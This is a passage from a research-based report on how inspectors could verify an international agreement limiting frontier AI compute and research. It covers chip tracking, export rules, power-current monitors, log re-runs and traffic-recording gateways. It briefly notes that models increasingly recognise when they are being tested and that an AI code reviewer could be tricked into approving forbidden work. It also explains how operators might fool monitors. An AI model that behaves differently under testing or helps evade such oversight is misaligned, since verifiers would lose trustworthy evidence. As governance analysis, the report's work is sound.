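Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to try to account for the world's frontier AI chips. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could explain most of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unexplained.

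Finding a chip's owner is easier than finding its location. A large cloud company may own a million chips without publishing where each one is, though an agreement could oblige it to report them. Even if only one million chips were unaccounted for, the 10,000 H100s in the example would be just 1 percent of them, and 0.05 percent of all the chips made. Chip accounting can therefore set an upper limit on the possible size of a hidden cluster. To rule out the example site by this method alone, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.95 percent of the world's chips.

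AI chip production is easier to track because very few factories make the chips. TSMC makes most of them and dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need. An auditor could compare their records with TSMC's. If the memory makers had shipped enough for 12 million chips and TSMC reported only 11 million, the companies would have to explain the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

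For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. They argue that even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

AI chips get harder to trace after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. A few large distributors also supply many small resellers around the world. Each sale adds another set of documents that someone could forge.

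In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, those involved set up non-working copies of servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If the charges are true, an inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list would have counted chips that were already in China.

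Chinese production also makes the count less reliable. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese company SMIC manufactures, and neither TSMC's records nor foreign customs data cover them. Satellites can photograph a known chip factory, but they can't show how many working chips it produces. To get a reliable total, inspectors would need China to give them access to its factories or their records. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of the chips it has.

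### Customs and payment records

Customs records can reveal a sudden rise in chip imports. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's imports with the needs of its declared data centers and asking about any large surplus. Banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already do with suspected money laundering. The example site would cost about $450 million, based on Epoch's estimate of the capital cost per unit of computing power for Omaha, and it is hard to spend that much without leaving some record. But if a Chinese buyer pays a Chinese supplier through a Chinese bank, foreign investigators may never see that record.

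Southeast Asia shows both the value and the limits of customs data. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Their imports were far larger than the size of their economies would suggest, but the figures did not show who was using the chips. Some had probably gone on to China illegally, but Chinese companies could also rent computing power in these countries over the internet, which many companies believed was legal.

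Counting chips by country is misleading because laboratories can rent compute abroad. Chips in Malaysia can train a model for a laboratory in Beijing. An American agency might locate every chip in China, find too few for a forbidden training run, and still miss one that a Chinese company carried out abroad. A Chinese agency that counted only the chips in the United States would face the same problem.

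### The American rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, began to restrict this kind of rental on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide substantial computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

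The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's maximum speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP and about 39 days to perform 10²⁴. The threshold is therefore low enough to expose a large training run, if suppliers report honestly. The limit applies to the combined capacity of connected data centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so a company can't avoid it by dividing its work among them.

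The rule's main benefit to a verifier is the information companies must collect. Exporters must find out how a foreign data center's operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If the operator won't disclose this, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report those shipments every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator also needs permission if it later starts providing a restricted customer with computing power above the threshold.

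These duties should give Washington a much better record of who rents large numbers of American chips abroad, though it is too early to know how complete the record will be. Data centers that already served restricted customers have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule doesn't cover Chinese chips that contain no American technology, and it gives Beijing no information about American labs.

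Companies may also challenge the restriction on remote access in court. The bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed new legislation.

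Host countries could provide a second source of data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reported. If Malaysia shared those figures, American officials could compare them with exporters' reports.

### Checking where a chip is

A government could also check the location of chips after they leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald propose a method that uses the time a chip takes to answer a message:

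1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message.
2. The chip answers with a code that only its own secret key can produce, which proves its identity.
3. The server measures the delay and calculates how far away the chip could be.

A server can work out how far away a chip could be by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip can be no more than 200,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres away. If a chip that should be in Singapore answers a server there in 4 milliseconds, it must be within about 400 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less about the chip's location, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip.

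The method would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have already tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own version. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

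The checks work only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so they would not detect chips that smugglers divert in transit. A capable owner could also interfere with the timing, and anyone who gained control of a trusted server could falsify the results. Makers of Chinese chips would have to add the feature themselves.

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods by how reliably each would catch a violation. They designed the methods for American export controls but suggest that they could also help monitor international agreements. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, not test results.

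| Method | What the verifier does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Follows a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low |
| On-site inspection | Compares the chips in a data center with the records | High |
| Remote video inspection | Watches the chips through cameras in the data center | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Tells staff with a camera where to go and what to show | Medium |
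| Random return request | Asks the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High |
| Delay-based location check | Times a chip's answer to a trusted server | High |
| Deeper customer checks | Looks for hidden owners behind a buyer | Medium |
| Audit of customer checks | Reviews whether the exporter examined its customers properly | Medium |
| Line-of-business check | Compares the buyer's stated use with its known business | Low |
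| Cloud audit | Adds up the computing power that a provider has rented to each customer | Medium |

The bureau could check chips without sending an inspector by requesting the return of a random sample. It would choose serial numbers from a register and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If smugglers had removed 5 percent of a company's chips, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were missing, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. The staff receiving the chips would also need to recognise a false serial number or a replica.

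Removing a few chips should cause little disruption. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that staff already replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of faults. The larger obstacle is political, because the United States can make such requests a condition of selling chips but has no similar hold over chips that China makes for itself.

### Intelligence and defectors

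An insider can reveal what a building is for. Satellite images might show that a 14 MW data center exists, and purchase records might show that it contains H100s, but an engineer who works there could say that it is training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart also mention spies, accidental leaks and intercepted communications from AI developers, data centers and chip producers.

Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for reliable information. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their evidence. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million. A similar offer might attract an engineer in another country, but that person would risk far more than losing a job. A determined government could stop staff from having any contact with foreigners,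 and a smaller project has fewer people who might talk.

Insiders can also lie. Before the Iraq War, an Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States presented his claims to the UN Security Council in 2003, and he later admitted he had invented them. A government that received a similar report about a secret AI project would want to check it against satellite images, electricity data or chip records before accusing anyone.

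Combining methods should make detection more likely. If three independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of finding a site, together they would have a 78 percent chance. In practice, the methods aren't fully independent, because a smaller site has less cooling equipment, uses less electricity, costs less and employs fewer people, which weakens most of them at once. The size of the site has less effect on tracking each chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden data centers will fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared sites.

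A government that finds a hidden site may also hesitate to say so, because the evidence could expose a spy or a secret satellite capability. In 2021, independent researchers used commercial satellite images to reveal a new field of missile silos in China. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* suggests that Washington may already have known about the silos and kept quiet to protect its sources. After the researchers published, the US military could confirm the discovery without revealing how it knew. Public databases of large AI data centers could likewise let a government discuss those sites without revealing its sources. If only a spy had found a small site, the government would have to risk exposing the spy or keep the evidence to itself.

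## What could inspectors check in a data center?

Inspectors inside a data center could learn more than a foreign government can detect from outside. If a state declared a site with 100,000 H100s and let foreign inspectors in, they could determine within days how many chips were there. To find out what the chips had been used for, they would need records and measuring equipment that both governments accept, and most of that equipment does not exist yet.

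### Counting chips and watching the doors

A typical H100 server holds eight chips, so the site would have about 12,500 servers. Inspectors could walk the rows, compare serial numbers with the state's declaration and open a random sample of servers to confirm that the chips are genuine. Scher and Thiergart believe states could start doing this immediately if the host granted access. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and also considers physical inspection ready to use. The main drawback of inspection is the labour, since inspectors see the site only while they are there.

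Seals and cameras can monitor a data center between visits, as they do at nuclear plants. Inspectors could also watch the doors, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, and keep a running total of the chips that arrive and leave. Some chips would move for legitimate repairs. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year found at an American supercomputing center, staff would swap about nine faulty chips a week. They would have to break seals each time, so an inspector would need to watch the repair or a camera would need to record it.

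A government may also try to falsify the evidence, and it has far more resources than a company that cheats on an audit. To protect against tampering, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, therefore calls for guards, controlled access, and inspections of how the equipment is wired and installed, in addition to seals.

The easiest claim to check about a chip's use is that it is switched off. With cooling, 100,000 busy H100s draw about 140 megawatts, so a meter on the supply line would show whether the whole site was idle. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, if no available method can show that chips are being used within the rules, the operator must power them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

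### Measuring the power supply of each chip

The current a chip draws varies with the work it is doing, and a sensor clamped to the supply cable can record the pattern without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not encountered before. One method of disguising training as inference cut detection to between 48 and 88 percent, but a further test raised it to at least 98 percent.

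Inspectors could monitor a GPU's supply current to check whether it is running only the declared work. They can't anticipate every way an operator might disguise forbidden work, so the method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) records only the permitted work and flags whatever looks different. In a day of testing on a single H200, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator corrupts the recording of permitted work, the monitor can miss hidden training. Testing the monitor with a known training job exposes only some of these failures.

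In April, Ansari had found no published figures for how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as training, so Kimpson's result starts to fill that gap. The result is hard to extend to a whole data center. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier might ignore alarms unless thousands of chips raised them together, since a large training run would involve that many, but neither study tested this. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million weights.

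Inspectors could instead try to make large training runs impractical. During training, chips constantly send each other updates to the model's weights, while a chatbot's answers are short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a link to the outside that could carry text but would be too slow for training updates. This would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

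Ansari is less confident in this approach because newer training methods need much less communication. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether these methods can scale to the largest ones. A limit on connections might still slow a violation, but a verifier would be unwise to rely on it alone.

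### Checking a log by repeating the work

A log kept by the operator could provide much more detail than a power sensor. The verifier would not have to take the log on trust, because a computer can repeat a sample of the recorded work. Several proposals share the same basic procedure:

1. The operator records each job, including the model, the code, the data or users' questions, the settings and the result. During training, it also saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals.
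2. A computer turns each piece of the log into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives the hash immediately, while the operator keeps the data. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but it prevents the operator from quietly rewriting the log later.
3. The verifier picks pieces of the log at random.
4. The operator sends the data for those pieces to a computer that both sides trust. This computer checks the data against the hashes and does the work again.
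5. The computer compares the new results with the logged ones and tells the verifier only whether they match.

For inference, a piece of the log might be one question and its answer. For training, it might be the work between two saved copies of the model. The trusted computer would start from the earlier copy, train it on the same data and check whether the result matches the later copy.

Training takes much longer to check. Suppose a piece of the training run covers one minute of work by 10,000 chips. A trusted computer with 100 similar chips would need about 100 minutes to repeat it, and about three weeks to repeat 300 such pieces. Ansari lists these checks among the methods that still need research, because nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

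A match shows that the operator did the work it declared, but that work may still break the rules. The trusted computer already has the model and data, so it could also test them for a violation, such as forbidden biological data, and report only the result.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Even an honest re-run can give a slightly different result, because chips round numbers as they calculate. If a machine that keeps only three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this to 101. AI chips handle many users' requests in batches, and changing the batch size can change the order of the additions.

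*MarginGate* (2026) tested two of Meta's Llama models on mathematics and programming problems and found that changing only the batch size altered between 0.32 and 0.59 percent of the tokens (words or parts of words). At a rate of 0.5 percent, a 300-token answer would have only a 22 percent chance of coming out exactly the same. One changed token can also change the rest of the answer.

The verifier can avoid that second problem by comparing the answers one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has a trusted copy of the model predict each token, then compares the prediction with the operator's output. Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, so both runs must use the same random seed, a starting number that fixes those choices. In tests using 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly when an operator had run a model with much less precise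 numbers than it claimed.

The verifier still must decide how many differences to accept. It could repeat many jobs known to be honest, count the differences and set the limit just above the normal range. If 0.5 percent of tokens differ, an honest piece of 1,000 tokens would have about five differences on average. With a limit of 15, fewer than one in 10,000 such pieces would fail, assuming the differences occur independently. A lower limit would produce more false accusations, but a higher one would make cheating harder to detect.

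Better software could remove most of the differences. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released programs that give identical results whatever the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. The verifier could then demand a nearly exact match, if the operator also logged details such as the software version and if the trusted computer reproduced the original hardware's behaviour.

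### How many pieces to check

If a fraction p of the logged pieces are false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the pieces in the log are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one. That chance is almost the same whether the log has a million pieces or a billion. To find a smaller share of false pieces, the verifier needs proportionally more checks. If 0.1 percent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

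One percent may be too much to overlook, though. On a site with 100,000 H100s, it equals 1,000 chips working full time. Over 290 days they could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run. To enforce that cap, a verifier would have to find false entries that make up only 0.1 percent of the log. It could spread the 3,000 checks over the whole period, or about ten a day.

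The 95 percent figure also assumes that the operator commits to the log before learning which pieces the verifier will choose, that each piece represents the same amount of chip time, and that every false piece fails when the trusted computer re-runs it. If only half the false pieces failed, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of exposing the cheating.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the log is complete. An operator could truthfully log the work of 99,000 chips and omit the other 1,000, and every re-run the verifier ordered would still match. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the logged work with the total work estimated from power meters. But the missing chips would use only about 1 percent of the site's electricity, and ordinary differences in power use between jobs could hide that much.

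### Recording all traffic into and out of the building

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, because a secret job is more useful if its results can leave the building. The verifier could later pick any part of the record and require the operator to show which declared job produced it. If the operator couldn't, its log of declared jobs would be incomplete or false.

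All outside connections would pass through a gateway that handles outgoing data in three steps:

1. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender could use for a hidden message and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
2. It calculates a hash for each group of packets.
3. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the full data.

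Ordinary internet security requires some of the overwritten parts to be random. Each side supplies a number without knowing the other's, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

The operator also needs protection from the verifier, who could guess a very short message by hashing every likely possibility. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could do this within a month for ordinary text of fewer than seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or calculating each hash over many packets.

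Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared. The researchers tested a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data center connection carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. They point out that faster versions of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of similar devices to record trades. But someone still has to combine the parts and let experts try to defeat the assembled gateway.

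The costs look modest. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small sum for parts. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, they estimate the operator would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year. The hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. At the same price, drives for the verifier's hashes would cost about €3.6 million. Both figures assume very wasteful storage, so the real costs could be much lower.

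The largest remaining gap is the tolerance for honest differences between the original answers and the re-runs, because an operator could hide information in those small variations. In the worst case, where the operator controls every answer and runs the cluster at full capacity, 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. More exact re-runs would shrink the gap. The other leaks the researchers estimated through the gateway were far smaller once their countermeasures were in place.

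The gateway also can't stop a secret job from running, and it would not detect results that stay inside the building. An undeclared model could do research there and send out only a few short conclusions. To catch this, the verifier would need to monitor the connections between the chips as well, and the researchers are working on equipment for that. Inspectors would also have to make sure the building had no other link to the outside.

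### Why neither side would trust the other's chips

The gateway would be simpler if one processor that both governments trusted did all the recording. But an advanced chip contains tens of billions of transistors, and its maker keeps much of the design secret. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip. Some techniques might reveal the structure, but they would destroy the chip.

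Someone could also hide a weakness in a chip during design or manufacture that no software update could remove. Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a 2026 survey, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, that no single way of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Chinese and American officials would each have reason to distrust a monitoring chip from the other country in their own labs.

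In the proposed gateway, each government would rely on its own processors and monitor what the other side's processors sent. Optical splitters, which are simple glass components that divide the light in a fibre, make this possible by giving both sides the same signal. The operator can calculate the hashes independently to confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else, and the verifier can check in the same way that the operator hasn't altered them.

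### Security features on the chip

Many AI chips already have security features that could help a verifier. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two. Attestation lets a chip prove to an outsider that it is a genuine Nvidia product with up-to-date security software. Confidential computing keeps data secret inside a protected part of the chip and lets outsiders verify which code is running there.

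Baker and colleagues think that features built into the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, because they work where the computing happens. A log made by the chip itself would be harder to falsify than one written by the operator's staff. But manufacturers designed the current features mainly for cloud services, and Ansari warns that they do not protect the chip from physical attack. This matters in an inspected data center, where the party that might cheat has the chips in its own building.

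Future chips could count their own operations in tamper-resistant hardware. In one design, a separate processor in a sealed enclosure monitors all instructions and data passing to and from the AI chip. Another design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip that would take up less than 1 percent of its area. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and another four years to get it into enough data centers. If they started in January 2027, it would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

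A state with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. Ansari therefore argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. A flaw introduced at the factory is a more serious danger, because it could affect a whole production run.

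### A data center that both sides verify

Checks based on a log also need a trusted computer to repeat the logged work. That computer would handle frontier models, private conversations and perhaps military data, which neither government would send to a machine the other controlled. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties would build, maintain and secure together.

The operator's own data center would produce hashes of its code, models and data. The operator would then send these files, encrypted, to the neutral site, where a computer would confirm that they matched the hashes. The verifier could supply tests that the operator would not see in advance. Only the results would leave the site, so the operator would learn nothing useful about the tests and the verifier would not see the model.

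Harack and colleagues describe producing the hashes either with the confidential computing features already on some chips or with recording equipment added to the network. Cankaya and colleagues propose a detailed version of the second approach, so their proposal would complement the neutral data center. Using both approaches would provide a second check if one failed.

Part of the idea has worked in a small demonstration. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the American AI company Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without having to show each other their data. But they were willing partners, and a neutral data center would have to withstand the intelligence services of two rival states.

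The governments would also have to agree on a location for the shared site. Either country could seize or tamper with a site in its own territory, while a site in a third country would require both to send their most valuable secrets abroad. Scher and Thiergart call shared trusted computing "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* follows a stricter rule that confidential data must never leave the monitored facility, even encrypted. The re-runs would then have to take place on the operator's premises rather than at a neutral site.

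### Which methods are ready?

Ansari's April 2026 survey is the most detailed recent assessment, but it has no separate rating for recording all traffic or for a jointly verified data center. On its scale, a "near-term" method still needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | How many chips are on site | Ansari: ready now |
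| Power meter for the whole site | Whether the chips are busy | Ansari: ready now for rough checks |
| Current sensor on each chip | Whether a chip is training a model | Kimpson: worked on one chip, but depends on an honest reference recording |
| Re-running logged training | Whether the declared training took place | Ansari: needs research |
| Recording all outside traffic | Whether undeclared results left the building | Cankaya and colleagues: software simulation only |
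| Existing chip attestation | Whether a chip is genuine and runs approved software | Ansari: near-term for commercial use, but needs research to resist a state |
| Operation counter on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Ansari: needs research |
| Jointly verified data center | Whether logged work is real and obeys the rules | Harack and colleagues: still needs a realistic plan for construction |

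Koopmanschap and Barten, who reviewed eight proposals in July 2026, consider a combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, chip features and re-runs technically sufficient to prevent violations at monitored sites. But Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are also the least developed.

Much of this disagreement comes from how the two surveys define success. Ansari asks whether each method works well enough to rely on, while Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether inspectors could prevent a violation by any means, including a complete shutdown. They would switch the chips off wherever monitoring left too much doubt, so their conclusion doesn't depend on every method working. Their survey also leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles.

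Estimates of how soon engineers could close the gaps also differ. Harack and colleagues expect a full verification system to take a few years, but think that monitoring devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a separate monitoring processor for existing chips could be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could probably get around both chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. The 2026 experiments with current sensors made some of that progress, but only on single chips in a laboratory.

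With today's methods, inspectors could therefore verify a chip count or a shutdown far more reliably than a claim that 100,000 busy chips were only answering customers' questions. But a shutdown would be an expensive substitute for better monitoring. At the cost per chip used earlier for the hidden site, it would idle a data center worth about $4.5 billion and stop any hospital or business services that the agreement allowed.

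## What could inspectors check in a research lab?

A data center with 100,000 H100s performs 10²¹ FLOP in about 20 seconds. As noted earlier, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more compute than that. A verifier could therefore account for 99.99 percent of the site's chip time in a month and still miss a dozen projects of that size.

Some research needs no chips. A researcher can work out a new training method on a whiteboard, and switching to better training data may not change a team's compute records.

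Chip monitoring misses more research when fewer new ideas need a large test. Scher notes that earlier studies reached different conclusions about how much a shortage of compute holds research back, and that no public evidence settles the question. An agreement that bans research would therefore need evidence about what people and AI systems in a lab are working on. Scher lists 28 ways to get this evidence or make violations less likely: eight for secret projects, twelve for labs that declare themselves, five for declared chips, and three to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

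### Code, experiments and training data

For declared labs, Scher gives the highest priority to code review by AI. An AI system would read all of a lab's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. It would report to inspectors only what bears on compliance, for example that a file contains a new training algorithm. This could catch an experiment too small to stand out in the compute records, as long as someone wrote the code on a monitored machine and not on a private laptop. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the review covers every change and that nobody has tricked the AI system into approving forbidden work.

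A lab could instead keep its own records of meetings, code changes and chip use, and hand over what inspectors request. Scher expects labs to accept this more readily than having inspectors in the building, but considers the records weaker evidence. Inspectors could partly check the records against the lab's product releases. If a released model has an ability that nothing in the records explains, the records are probably incomplete.

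Scher also wants inspectors to review the code used for training on monitored clusters. Someone who discovers a better method on a few hidden chips will want to use it on a large cluster, and inspectors are likely to know about the large ones. Inspectors would then catch the method in the code review, unless the violator also had a hidden cluster large enough for the final training run.

As AI systems do more of the research, inspectors could learn more about it from logs of inference, much as they could from a researcher's notebook. Many AI companies already run classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests and answers. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily set these to flag AI research too, but would find it much harder to prove to an outsider that the classifier sees every request. Users can also disguise their requests, for example by asking for help with a weather model and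 then reusing the code to train a language model. Inference takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks this method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all chips.

Training data is harder to check. Researchers have proposed ways to verify that a developer used particular data to train a model, but Scher says they need more work before inspectors could rely on them. Inspectors would also need rules to apply. Possible rules he mentions include a limit on text written by other AI systems and a 5 percent cap on code, meant to keep the model from becoming good at AI research. Under that cap, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could still learn from 500 billion tokens of code, so he pairs it with a maximum score on tests of AI research skill.

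Such tests can also help detect violations. If an agreement has frozen both compute and research, a sudden improvement in a model suggests that somebody broke the rules. But testing requires the lab to hand over the model, and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher would treat a surprising score only as a reason to investigate further.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

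Staff can discuss a forbidden project on a walk, leaving no record for a code reviewer to find. Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects, and both could start without new technology. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The American securities regulator's reward programme, described earlier, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

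Inspectors could interview researchers and ask whether they have done forbidden work since the ban began. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a chemical plant. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect an honest researcher from harassment, but anyone who wanted to expose a government project would have to do so in front of a government official.

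Scher suggests adding lie detectors to interviews, though he notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening staff. A suspicious reading might still prompt more questions. A cheaper step would be to have at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Scher thinks this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, but it would give each signatory a reason to ask what colleagues are doing.

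Recent events at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, suggest that staff may hesitate to talk even to invited outsiders. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an agreement would need to state what employees may tell inspectors and protect them when they do.

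### The whole-lab inspection proposal

Most of the methods in Scher's list limit what inspectors see. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, proposes giving them access to nearly everything. It argues that human inspectors could monitor a slowdown with existing technology if the United States and China gave up most of the secrecy around their AI work. This is a response to sceptics who say the two countries cannot agree to slow AI development until engineers have built monitoring equipment that protects secrets and resists tampering by a state.

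Under whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier labs. They could walk through offices and data centers, examine hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. They could see roughly what a company's head of security sees, but could not change anything.

To enforce a ban on automated AI research, inspectors would do four things:

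1. Find the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are research into making models more capable.
2. Limit how long AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can work without a person.
3. Monitor how much compute the lab devotes to running models for its own use.
4. Make sure that no AI system can start a training run or approve a new release.

Suppose a lab normally uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips to run models for its own staff. If it started using 40,000 without adding staff, inspectors would ask what the extra models were doing, and could then read the logs.

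To enforce limits on post-training, inspectors would test a model before and after the training and could forbid its release if its abilities had grown too much. They could also look at the training data to see which skills the lab was trying to improve, such as coding or medical diagnosis. An agreement might permit training that makes a model harder to misuse, or that helps with a narrow field of medicine, while forbidding training that raises the model's general ability.

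Stationing inspectors on site has a domestic precedent. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But they are US officials inspecting US plants, and the process they check changes far more slowly than AI research.

### Do the records exist?

AI Frontiers expects the digital access to be simple to set up because labs already keep the necessary records. It says companies constantly log their experiments and the jobs that staff run on their chips. This is plausible, since researchers need the logs to compare results and managers need them to allocate chips. OpenAI has also agreed to show selected outside assessors some of its training data, intermediate versions of models and monitoring records.

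The commentary makes a stronger claim about staff, that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help automate work. This claim relies on AI Frontiers alone. Scher supports the weaker claim that monitoring software is widespread in companies and in classified government work, but says it would be new for outside inspectors to oversee it on researchers' devices. Neither source describes what Chinese labs record, which an American inspector would need to know.

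If labs don't already record screens and keystrokes, whole-lab inspection would take longer to set up but would still be possible, because an agreement could require them to install recording software. A more serious problem is that labs can have the records and still fail to notice what is happening on their own systems, as happened in 2026.

### What OpenAI missed in July 2026

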